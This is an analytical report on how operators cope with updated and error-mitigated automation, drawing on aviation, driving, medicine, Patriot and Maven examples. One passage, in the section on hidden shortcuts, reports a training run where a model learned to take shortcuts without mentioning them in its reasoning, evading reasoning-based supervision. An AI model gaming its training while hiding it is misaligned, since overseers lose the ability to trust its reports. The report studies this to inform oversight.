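Drivers experience similar changes when a carmaker updates driver-assistance software over the air, but an error can put them in danger before they can report it. On 23 October 2021 Tesla released version 10.3 of its Full Self-Driving beta. Some cars gave false collision warnings, and the fault could also make them brake unnecessarily. Drivers reported the problem within hours, and Tesla began to restore the previous version the next day. It later recalled 11,704 cars, though it knew of no crashes or injuries.

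That fault was easy to notice, but a change in where the software fails may not be, because a driver discovers it only on reaching a junction that the software now handles badly. Endsley's record of six months of driving a Tesla Model S, published in 2017, describes updates that changed how the car behaved and left the driver to work out the differences. The record is useful because Endsley is an expert on situation awareness, but it covers only one driver.

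Crash records contain little evidence of what drivers believed. In April 2024, US regulators began examining whether Tesla's recall of two million cars, which had added more alerts for inattentive drivers, was working. They had learned of 20 crashes involving cars that had received the update. Those crashes raise doubts about the alerts, but they cannot show whether the drivers had misunderstood the new software, ignored it or been distracted.

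Similar gaps exist for other operators. The studies of negative flips had no operators, so they measure how often trust in the old version would be misplaced, not how often a person would fail to notice. The box-sorting experiment measured people, but they sorted imaginary boxes. Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026), in *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI*, argue that rapid improvement makes fixed mental models obsolete, but they rely on theory and earlier research. Hatherley warns of health risks while doctors adjust to an updated system, but bases the warning on Bansal and colleagues' experiments.

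A better study would follow the same operators through a real update. Carmakers could do this with data many of their cars already record. They could find the kinds of road on which a new version does worse than the old one, then check whether drivers used to the old version take over later on those roads than drivers new to the system. A hospital could compare its doctors in the same way, using cases where the update changed the system's output.

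## Does preventing most errors make the remaining ones harder to handle?

Updates change where a system makes errors, while error mitigation removes many errors before the operator sees them. Mitigation usually benefits patients, passengers and customers, but it may leave the operator with a less accurate understanding of the system. The new doctor, for example, believed that the hospital's model was good with elderly people when a rule was compensating for its errors. Mitigation can make recovery harder by hiding a fault while it grows, leaving operators too few failures to learn from, and removing the errors that follow a pattern, so that the remaining errors have no pattern.

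### Faults that grow out of sight

Bainbridge noticed that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by working against its effects. For example, if a tank's insulation is failing, a controller that keeps the tank at a steady temperature will heat it harder and harder, and the reading in the control room will barely change until the heater reaches full power. She wanted the automation to detect unusual movements in the process, and wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously". She also advised against designing computers to get worse gradually under strain, as humans can, because a gradual decline is hard to monitor. Engineers call this gradual decline graceful degradation.

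On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 with 274 people on board was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet, about ten hours after leaving Taipei for Los Angeles. The outer right engine of Flight 006 lost power, so the aircraft tended to turn and roll to the right. Pilots normally correct this with the rudder, but the autopilot had no control over the rudder. It held the wings level by turning the control wheel to the left, and it could turn the wheel no further than 22.9°. The flight recorder's data, from NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), show what happened next:

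| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | About 2° left |
| 10:13:05 | 20° left | About 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left (the autopilot's limit) | About 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | Still near the limit | Level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right |

For more than a minute the wheel kept turning while the aircraft hardly moved. The captain was watching the airspeed fall. The wheel was the only other sign in the cockpit at that stage that the situation was getting worse, and it was not among the instruments he regularly scanned. At 10:14:50 he disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster, without realising how far the aircraft had already rolled.

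The aircraft then fell about 31,000 feet in under two and a half minutes. In cloud, the pilots lost track of which way up they were and thought their working attitude indicators had failed. The flight engineer wrongly concluded that the other three engines had also stopped. The captain regained control when he could see the horizon again, and landed in San Francisco with large parts of the tail missing and two people seriously injured.

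The NTSB mainly blamed the captain for concentrating on the engine and the airspeed and neglecting his other instruments. But it also found that "the autopilot effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control". The accident was still avoidable. Under his training manual, the captain should have trimmed the rudder and disconnected the autopilot after the engine failed, but he did neither in time. The same engine had lost power on two flights earlier that week, and those crews had restarted it at a lower altitude without further trouble. But because the autopilot masked the problem, the captain had little reason to hurry during the three minutes and 40 seconds when it was easy to correct.

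Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, blamed the autopilot's silence rather than automation itself. He asked readers to imagine that the captain had handed the controls to the first officer instead. The first officer would probably have said something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". An autopilot could also report that it was compensating more than usual.

Norman's other cases support him. In a 1987 incident, an autopilot silently corrected for a fuel leak that was making one wing lighter than the other. When the second officer mentioned an odd fuel reading, the captain looked around and noticed that the wheel had turned. A person's silence had much the same effect in a 1979 crash that involved no automation. The captain became incapacitated during a landing, and the first officer did not realise it because this captain rarely answered him anyway.

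Norman complained that cockpits already had too many alarms, each triggered when one instrument's reading crossed a threshold. He also admitted that nobody yet knew how to present continual feedback well.

### Retries, silent routing and hidden shortcuts

AI products contain many small mechanisms that compensate in the same way, the simplest of which is the retry. Suppose an AI agent's search tool fails one time in ten, and the agent's software tries up to three times before reporting an error. If the attempts are independent, the user sees an error in one search out of 1,000 (0.1³ = 0.001). If the tool's failure rate triples, she sees an error in about one search out of 37. Even when half of all attempts fail, seven searches in eight still succeed. The developer could see the decline in a log of retries, but the user would at most notice that the agent had become slower. If the tool then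 stops working entirely, every search fails, and it seems to her that a dependable tool has broken without warning.

Silent routing means sending a request to a different model without telling the user. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began choosing automatically between a fast model and a slower one that reasons at length. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the automatic switcher had been broken for part of launch day, which had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". He promised to make it clearer which model was answering. In September, OpenAI began testing a system that moved some sensitive or emotional messages to another model, one message at a time. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, said ChatGPT would name the active model if users asked.

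Routing can improve answers, for example by sending distressed users to a more careful model and hard questions to a slower, stronger one. But the user then forms a mental model of different systems as if they were one. If the stronger model handles her hard questions, she learns to trust "ChatGPT" with them. When the router fails, the weaker model gets those questions, and she has no reason to check its answers more closely than before.

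Developers can also hide errors without meaning to. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone supervising the model by reading its reasoning would have seen a large improvement but been less able to catch the remaining shortcuts. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

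This was a single training run, so the exact figures may not apply to other models. Still, the difference between the shortcut and the retry matters for recovery. An engineer can read about every retry later in a log, but a shortcut that the model never mentions leaves no such record, so somebody has to find it by examining the work itself.

### Too few failures to learn from

Operators learn where a system fails largely by seeing it fail. If it fails at random on a share p of cases, the chance that an operator sees no failure in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. At one failure per 1,000 cases, a doctor who has handled 1,000 patients has a 37% chance of never having seen one. Such a doctor could conclude from her experience, without being careless, that she can trust the system completely. Wickens's *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias* gives the same rate as an example of a "black swan", a failure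 that some users meet but the typical user never does.

Researchers have mostly studied the related question of what happens as automation takes over more of a task. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did a given job more independently, or if it went beyond gathering and analysing information to choosing an action and carrying it out. The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by results, then measured how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (perfect agreement).

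| Measure | Studies | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance when people had to take over after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation went with better performance in normal operation and worse performance after a failure. Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The harm after a failure seemed greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. Among the six studies that spanned this change, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, but that figure appears to rest on only two of them, because the other four did not measure how people took over.

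The meta-analysis has other weaknesses. Most of the participants were students. The rankings recorded only whether a difference was statistically significant, so they cannot show how much worse people became. Endsley's automation conundrum covers both how much of the job the machine does and how often it fails, but the meta-analysis tests only the first, and error mitigation mainly changes the second.

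### The challenge from nuclear control rooms

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect with professional operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. They had argued earlier that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, which would make it risky to predict control-room behaviour from experiments on simpler tasks.

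Their operators used a computerised system that helped them test the plant's pressure-relief system, in a manual version and three increasingly automated ones. During the test, a valve failed to close. Crews with more automation handled the failure no worse than those with less, and they scored higher on the study's measure of situation awareness. The researchers concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

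The model's supporters published a reply. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, where DOA stands for degree of automation, made five objections:

- The valve failed, but the computerised aid did not. An aid that keeps working may well help people to deal with a fault in the plant.
- The awareness test asked how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
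- The operators themselves reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation, and the researchers gave this little weight.
- There were only eight crews in each condition, which may have been too few to reveal a difference.
- The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures.

The first objection is the most damaging, because the experimenters had to take people's help away to test whether they cope badly when it disappears. The third is weaker than Wickens and colleagues suggest, since Endsley's review found that people judge their own situation awareness poorly. None of the objections strengthens the original evidence. Wickens and colleagues concede in their reply that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex work, and they say it is an open question whether the effect extends to such settings.

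The effect is fairly well supported in the laboratory, but there is too little evidence to say how large it is for experienced professionals. The nuclear study also indicates, though neither side emphasizes it, that mitigation can leave the operator no worse off, or better off, if it keeps working while something else fails. The danger comes when the mitigation itself fails, as the autopilot did when its wheel reached the limit.

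Adding a second layer helps only if it does not fail at the same time as the first. In a simulation in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), people had two aids for finding aircraft on conflicting paths, a simple one that highlighted aircraft and a more advanced one. Having both could help when only the advanced aid failed. When the highlighting failed too, people were worse at detecting the failure, apparently because they had relied on the highlighting to tell them where to look. A developer who adds a filter, a retry and a fallback that all depend on the same data feed creates a similar problem.

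### Errors with no pattern

The easiest errors for a developer to fix are those somebody can describe, as the hospital did with its rule for patients over 75. Scattered errors with nothing visible in common remain because nobody can write a rule for them, and they are also the hardest for an operator to learn.

Bansal and colleagues examined this in *Beyond Accuracy*, using a box-sorting game like the one in their study of updates. They varied the AI's error boundary, which separates the boxes it gets right from those it gets wrong. Players did worse when describing the AI's failures took a longer rule, and when the AI failed on only some of the boxes that fitted the rule.

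Long rules are probably harder to learn because there are more of them to choose from. If a doctor can see ten yes-or-no facts about each patient, 20 possible rules use a single fact, such as "lives alone", 180 combine two facts, and 960 combine three. She has to find the right rule from a handful of mistakes, and each mistake that mitigation prevents leaves her with one fewer to learn from.

Randomness causes a different problem, because it limits how much even a player who has learned everything there is to learn can earn. The last column gives the most a player could earn on average if the AI is right on 80% of all boxes, blue squares make up a fifth of the boxes, and the payoffs are the same as in the study of updates (4 cents for accepting a right answer and −16 cents for accepting a wrong one). These limits are calculated and are not results from the experiment.

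| Error rate on blue squares | Error rate on other boxes | Highest possible earnings per box |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 3.2 cents |
| 90% | 2.5% | 2.8 cents |
| 70% | 7.5% | 2.0 cents |
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.2 cents |
| 20% | 20% | 0 |

The AI is equally accurate in every row. In the last row, its errors are spread evenly, so knowing its history doesn't help the player, and she might as well sort every box herself.

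Mitigation can also leave errors that are individually harder to recognise. For example, a chatbot might make 100 mistakes, of which 80 are obvious and 20 look plausible. If a filter catches 95% of the obvious ones and 20% of the plausible ones, the total falls to 20, but 16 of those look plausible. Someone who relies on noticing nonsense could catch 80% of the mistakes before the filter was added, but only 20% of those that remain.

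However, scattered errors matter less as they become rarer. If the box-sorting AI made random errors on only 2% of boxes, a player who accepted everything would earn 3.6 cents a box (0.98 × 4 − 0.02 × 16). That is more than anyone could earn from the 80% accurate version with perfectly predictable failures. But if mistakes cost much more, accepting everything would still lose money.

### Changes to Maven after the Minab strike

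On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. It killed more than 150 people, mostly children, and outdated data was the likely cause, according to *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026). The United States struck 1,000 targets that day with the help of the Maven Smart System, an AI command-and-control system made by Palantir. Maven's exact role in selecting the school remains uncertain. The US military has not officially acknowledged responsibility for the strike (The Yeshiva World, *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, 2026).

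Palantir then upgraded Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, tightened its targeting procedures and used more AI to verify intelligence. These are sensible responses to a disaster caused by old data, but this kind of error mitigation can also mislead an operator, because a second software check now comes between her and the raw intelligence.

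There appears to be no public account of what the military told Maven's users about the changes. Such details may be classified, so users may still have been informed. An analyst who hears only that the system now checks its intelligence could reasonably spend less time checking the age of a photograph herself. She would need to know whether the re-review looks for new information or rereads the same records, since rereading an outdated database may give the same wrong answer. She would also need to know what happens to a target that fails the check. If Maven shows it to her with a warning, she learns where the intelligence tends to be out of date, but if Maven just removes it from the list, the recommendations improve without her learning about the weakness behind them.

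Keating quotes Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, on a related problem. Schneider says there were always bad intelligence officers who did not ask where their data came from, but AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the source.

### When fewer failures outweigh worse recovery

None of this shows that mitigation does more harm than good. If it prevents enough failures, the total harm falls even though operators handle each remaining one worse. Let N be the number of cases, p the share that fail, and r the share of failures from which the operator recovers. The number of failures that do lasting harm is then

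N · p · (1 − r)

The figures below are illustrative and do not come from any real system:

| | Before mitigation | After mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a year | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Failures | 500 (5%) | 50 (0.5%) |
| Share the operator recovers from | 80% | 40% |
| Failures that do lasting harm | 100 | 30 |

The operator now misses three failures in five instead of one in five, but the number of harmful failures has dropped by 70%. Because she originally missed a fifth of failures, any mitigation that cuts total failures by more than four-fifths would reduce the number of harmful ones even if she caught none of the rest.

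Mitigation is less likely to help where supervision was already excellent. If operators had been recovering from 99% of failures, mitigation that made them useless would have to prevent 99% of failures just to keep the number of harmful ones the same. In the earlier example, mitigation would also stop being worthwhile if the average harmful failure became more than about 3.3 times as serious. Masking can make failures more serious because it delays detection. On Flight 006, an engine failure that two other crews had handled routinely led to a fall of 31,000 feet.

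Aviation's history nevertheless suggests that preventing most errors improves safety overall. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* cites a count of 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand the automation or work with it. Norman, writing in the middle of that period, observed that accident rates had fallen as automation spread, and that most people credited the automation. Other improvements were made in the same years, so the correlation does not prove that automation caused the decline. Waymo's safety record also suggests that a system can prevent much harm with little human supervision.

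A developer can sometimes prevent errors and still let the operator learn from them. The hospital could keep its rule for patients over 75 and mark the names that the rule had added against the model's prediction. The list would be just as good, and a new doctor would see within a few weeks that the model was weak on elderly patients. Making automation visible in this way has some experimental support. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, concluded that it may offset the harm done by hidden automation in individual components of a plant. But in their third experiment, they did not find the same benefit for automation that carried out the steps of a procedure, which is closer to what an AI agent does.

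## Can training keep up with a changing system?

Error mitigation leaves operators with few failures to learn from, but an instructor can make an alarm fail in a simulation, where mistakes harm nobody. Most experiments on such training used systems that never changed, so they show how much training can achieve before an update makes part of it obsolete.

### Letting trainees see the system fail

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey taught 23 engineering students to supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when a fault occurred, diagnosed it and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. During training, it gave no alarm for two of the ten faults for about half the students and worked perfectly for the rest.

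The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid fail. The warned students learned from this one miss roughly what the others had learned in training, and when the aid later missed another fault, the two groups did about equally well (22% and 18% overlooked it).

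When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis for the last fault, about three-quarters of the students accepted it, whichever training they had received. An earlier experiment by members of the same team produced the reverse pattern. Students who saw wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they watched the system no more closely when the aid was silent.

People seem to learn to distrust an automated aid one function at a time, which is a problem when the system changes. Suppose an update stops the aid from missing faults but makes its diagnoses worse. Operators who trained on the old version would keep checking for missed faults and accept the bad diagnoses. To retrain them, an instructor would have to stage each kind of failure the new version is prone to, which is possible only if someone has identified those failures.

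*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* reports that an aid's failures affect users more strongly than its successes do, which helps explain why two staged failures had so much more effect than a warning. But a review of the field, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, even in experts. The spacecraft experiment partly supports this. A fifth of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had looked up everything they needed to reject it, so a habit of checking would not have prevented their mistake.

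### Rehearsed and unexpected emergencies

Airline pilots regularly practise responding to emergencies, but they usually know what is coming. In 2013 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 18 airline pilots on three abnormal events from their routine training. When the events were presented as they were in training, the pilots responded appropriately and similarly. When the same events came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely. Their routine training had given them little practice in recognising an emergency.

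Researchers in the Netherlands tested a remedy with 20 airline pilots, who spent about half an hour practising engine and rudder failures in a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft. For ten pilots, the researchers announced each failure in advance and repeated it in the same form. For the other ten, they mixed the failures, varied the wind and timing, and did not say beforehand what would go wrong.

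Afterwards, every pilot faced a flight in which one engine slowly lost power and the rudder then lost most of its effect, a combination none of them had practised. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, but only two of the ten with predictable practice did. Four of the other eight lost control in the air. When the surprise was a faulty airspeed indicator, which was unrelated to the practice, the groups did not differ significantly. Varied practice had apparently taught the pilots how uneven thrust, speed and the controls affect each other, without making them better at handling surprises generally.

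The variety took no extra flying time, which is encouraging. Operators who practise this way might cope with an update that rearranges familiar kinds of failure, but they would probably do less well with one that adds a new kind, as MCAS did for 737 MAX pilots. The test came soon after the practice, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

### The Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer

The US Army has built training much like the practice on "tough cases" that Hawley recommends for Patriot crews. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) describes a desktop program in which soldiers work through five increasingly difficult modules of an imaginary air battle. They decide which threats to deal with first, pick the facts that influenced those decisions, and compare their choices with those of experienced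 Patriot operators.

Twenty soldiers tried it, taking two hours and 13 minutes on average. Their scores, which measured agreement with the experts, fell from 76% in the easiest module to between 42% and 53% in the three hardest. Afterwards, the soldiers rated their skills as they had been before the training and as they were now. The ratings rose significantly in six of the 11 areas, including setting priorities and anticipating what hostile aircraft intended. They did not rise significantly for dealing with wrongly classified tracks, the problem behind the 2003 shootdowns.

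These results are weak evidence that the trainer works. The study had no comparison group, the modules got harder as the soldiers progressed, and people judge their own awareness poorly. No commissioned officers took part, although a lieutenant often makes the firing decision.

The trainer's design is more useful here than its results. To keep the program unclassified, its developers left out most of Patriot's technical operation and taught judgement about the air battle. Some soldiers complained that the threat information was out of date, but most of the lessons would still hold after a new software build. A soldier who has learned to ask what a hostile formation is trying to do can ask that with any version, though she would still have to learn separately where the new version misclassifies aircraft.

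### Getting to know an AI teammate

*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared two quick ways of introducing people to an AI system. In a surveillance game, sixty people each flew one aircraft and could give orders to a second one flown by the AI. They had to identify targets and then approach the hostile ones, at some risk, to identify their weapons. The AI's aircraft withstood damage better, so it made sense to give it the dangerous work.

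Twenty players read a six-page model card, a document describing how the AI made decisions and what it was good and bad at. Another 20 had a practice round with the AI. The rest learned only how to command it. All then played four rounds of four minutes each.

| | Model card | Practice round | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score per round | 1,287 | 1,295 | 1,275 |
| Correct answers about the AI's behaviour, out of 3 | 1.85 | 1.84 | 1.50 |

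None of these differences was statistically significant. Both kinds of preparation did lead players to send the AI on the dangerous work sooner, but by the last two rounds the groups were playing similarly. Eight readers of the model card said they needed a round or two before they could apply it. Many readers settled on letting the AI take all the risk, which was safe but ruled out the highest scores. Players who had practised were more willing to let the AI choose its own priorities, since they had seen it do so when nothing was at stake.

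In a game this simple, a short head start hardly affected the total. It would matter more if the AI changed every two rounds, because unprepared players would have to start again just as they were catching up. Earlier experience can also mislead. Among players who had either kind of preparation, those who knew about AI did worse on the questions (1.45 against 2.11), perhaps because they expected this AI to resemble others. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, warns of a similar "habit transfer", in which operators treat a new interface like the old one.

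In 2023 Hussein Mozannar and colleagues published an automated onboarding method, a short course that teaches new users where an AI system errs. An algorithm finds groups of cases in which people rely on the AI too much or too little, a language model describes each group, and users practise on examples with feedback. When people had to find traffic lights in blurred photographs with an AI's help, the course raised their accuracy by about 5%. It was less effective when they answered questions with a chatbot's help. A developer could rerun such a method for every new version of a system, which is much quicker than writing a new course by hand.

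### How long training takes

Courses for demanding supervisory jobs last far longer than these experiments. The table combines figures from Graves and colleagues with those in Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*.

| Training | Length |
|---|---|
| Certification event before a Patriot unit deploys | Up to 2 weeks |
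| Patriot Top Gun Course | 6 weeks |
| Patriot Master Gunner Course | 10 weeks |
| US Patriot crew member, from novice to qualified (2006 estimate) | 8 to 9 months |
| US air traffic controller, from novice to fully certified | 28 to 40 months |
| Israeli Patriot control officer, from novice to qualified | At least 31 months |

Even the longest of these may be about the minimum needed. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) cites Norman's rule of thumb that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert in any complex activity.

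Most of this training teaches the whole job, but an experienced operator needs to relearn only part of it after an update. Two cases are closer to this partial relearning. In the first, an air traffic controller moves to another control centre and does the same work in new airspace. According to Hawley and colleagues, the controller starts on-the-job training again, though an experienced controller may finish it faster than a beginner, who takes two to three years. In the second, the test unit for Patriot's Build 6 software trained from autumn 2005 to summer 2006 and still missed its performance targets. Hawley and Mares attribute this largely to the quality of the training.

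Training also takes time to prepare. The project that produced the Patriot trainer ran for 20 months. Hawley and Mares say that a simulated scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same trainees, because they start to recognise it and play to win. Hawley and Mares also want instructors to have recent experience of the job, but just after an update nobody has much experience of the new version. Graves and colleagues found that many of the soldiers who ran training in Patriot batteries had received little or no preparation for that role, even when the system was familiar.

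Commercial AI changes much faster. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. An organisation can skip releases, and the four models did not all replace one another, so few operators would have had to relearn four times. But the Pentagon's deadline for getting the latest commercial models to users within 30 days of release discourages skipping, and the companies decide how often to release a new one.

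### The break-even point

The payoffs in the box-sorting game give a rough idea of how quickly operators must relearn. A player who knows the old, 80% accurate AI perfectly earns 3.2 cents a box if it never changes. After an update that raises accuracy to 85% but puts every error on boxes where she trusts the AI, she earns 0.2 cents a box until she relearns it and 3.4 cents afterwards.

Let K be her earnings if the developer keeps the old version, S her earnings with a stale mental model of the new one, and L her earnings once she has learned it. If relearning takes up a share f of the time until the next update, updating pays when

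f · S + (1 − f) · L > K, or f < (L − K) / (L − S)

Here the limit is (3.4 − 3.2) / (3.4 − 0.2) = 0.0625, so she must relearn the system within about 6% of the time between updates. For someone who works 40 hours a week, that leaves very little time:

| Time between updates | Working hours | Hours available for relearning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 80 | 5 |
| 30 days | 171 | 11 |
| 1 year | 2,080 | 130 |

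The Patriot trainer would fit any of these rows, but a two-week certification event would fit only the last. A six-week course would be worthwhile only if the system then stayed the same for nearly two years.

Real operators may need many cases to learn what has changed. In the hospital example, the new readmission system makes 20 errors per 1,000 patients, all on elderly patients. If the doctor needs to see five errors to notice the pattern, she will need about 250 patients. At 1,000 patients a year, that takes three months, so by the 6% rule the hospital should update the system only once every four years.

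The 6% figure depends on several assumptions. It assumes that the player earns 0.2 cents until she suddenly understands everything. If her earnings rose steadily instead, the limit on relearning would double to 12.5% of the time. It also assumes that the new errors all fall on boxes she trusted, but this matters less. If they fell equally on all boxes and still followed a rule she could learn, the limit would be only 7.7%. If a mistake cost 40 cents instead of 16, the limit would fall to 3%.

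The assumption most favorable to the old system is that it will keep working equally well if left unchanged. Suppose instead that conditions change and it starts to fail on just four of the 80 boxes in every 100 where she trusts it. Her earnings fall to 2.4 cents a box, and the limit for the update rises from 6% to 31%. A developer who knows the old system is getting worse can therefore justify a much longer period of relearning.

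A bigger improvement has a similar effect, even if every remaining error still falls on a box she trusted:

| New system's accuracy | Stale mental model | After relearning | Longest worthwhile relearning, as a share of the time between updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.2 cents | 3.4 cents | 6% |
| 90% | 1.2 cents | 3.6 cents | 17% |
| 95% | 2.2 cents | 3.8 cents | 38% |
| 99% | 3.0 cents | 3.96 cents | 79% |

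Frequent small improvements are therefore the hardest to justify if they change where the system makes errors. A developer could combine several into one release so that operators have to relearn the system only once. But a combined release is harder to diagnose when something goes wrong, as Anthropic found when three changes to Claude Code overlapped. Urgent security fixes also can't wait for the next release.

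### Ways to shorten relearning

One way to keep training up to date is to let operators practise with the new version in a simulator before its release. For the readmission system, the simulator could be the new software running on last year's patient records. The hospital already knows which of those patients came back, so the doctor could see at once whether a prediction was right, instead of waiting weeks.

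In the game, practice before release helps little if it takes the operator away from her work. A player who spends the relearning period in a simulator earns nothing during it, and the limit is 5.9% instead of 6.25%. The main advantage of the simulator is that her mistakes harm nobody, which matters much more for a missile crew than for a clerk who drafts letters.

Training on a simulator can also mislead operators. Boeing's simulator left out the warnings that would accompany a faulty sensor, and a simulation based on last year's patients may not match next year's. The problem is worse if a system keeps learning in use. Puscas points out that it will learn differently in training and in operation, so the version an operator practised with may soon no longer exist. Operators could not train properly on such a system unless it had fixed versions, or at least pauses in its learning.

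Practice would be much shorter if it focused on cases where the system's predictions changed. A developer who tests both versions on the same 1,000 patients can identify the 20 new errors, and the doctor could review them in an afternoon instead of encountering them over a year. This is probably the most promising proposal, because relearning is slow mainly when informative cases are rare. It requires test cases with known answers, which may not exist for a condition such as sepsis, and it misses any change that the test cases don't cover. The doctor should also see some cases where the predictions stayed the same, or she may conclude that the new version is usually wrong and start overriding its good predictions.

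After-action reviews, in which a team goes over what it has just done, can correct remaining misunderstandings. Before some deployments, Patriot crews fight three or four simulated air battles a day, each lasting 20 to 45 minutes, and review every one. Graves and colleagues watched the staff change scenarios while running them, sometimes in response to what crews said over the radio. Hawley and Mares say a review should explain why each action was right or wrong, because a replay alone does little to correct a trainee's mental model.

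It is difficult to review an action afterwards when an AI took it and nobody knows why. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for people who build a house with an AI in the game Minecraft. The tool replays the session from both points of view and lets the person ask a language model about the AI's behaviour. The paper cites earlier work in which language models explained robots' behaviour clearly but not always accurately. A clear but wrong explanation could leave an operator with a worse mental model than before, so a reviewer should check each explanation against the record of what the AI did.

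The last proposal is staggered rollout, in which a few sites receive the new version before the others. This does not speed up relearning for the first group, but it limits the harm while they learn and produces people who know the new version well enough to teach it. It also lets the developer measure how long relearning takes. If experienced doctors at two hospitals still miss the new errors after three months, the developer has good reason to postpone the next update or change it.

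But anyone who works with both versions, such as a doctor who divides her week between two hospitals, would have to remember which one she was using. The same problem could arise within a single Patriot battery, which must have at least two certified control crews. The battery could retrain one crew while the other stayed on duty. But the crews take turns at the same equipment, so somebody would have to switch the software at each shift change and make sure the incoming crew knew which version was running.

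## Do explanations and notices of change help operators?

An operator who knows which version of a system is running may still not know what that version gets wrong.

"Transparency" can mean several kinds of information that could help an operator. In the hospital, a screen could explain one output, for example that the system left a patient off the list mainly because she had no recent admissions. It could show the system's current state and plans, such as low confidence or a pending blood test. It could describe where the system tends to fail, perhaps with elderly patients who live alone. Or it could show the doctor what Monday's update changed. Researchers have tested explanations of single outputs far more than notices of change, although only a notice directly informs the doctor that her mental model may be out of date.

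### Explanations of single outputs

The usual hope for explanations is that people will notice when the reason for an answer is bad. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* by asking people to price New York apartments with the help of a simple model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but some people also saw the model's formula. The simplest version of the formula used only floor area and number of bathrooms, and added $350,000 for each bathroom.

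People who saw the simplest formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. Participants then had to price an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula valued it at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom, which was far too much. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

The result held in a second experiment with lower prices, but not in a third, where people wrote down their own price before they saw the model's. It returned in a fourth experiment, but essentially disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula's numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. The four experiments had 3,800 participants, none of them recruited as property experts. People who saw the formula had a better structural model of the system,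 but a one-line warning about the apartment did more to help people catch the error.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, so that each could correct the other. Its 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school entrance test. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%. Those who also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, reached 88%. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Explanations written by a person did no better.

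Book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw its explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less because its mistakes on book reviews were easy to see.

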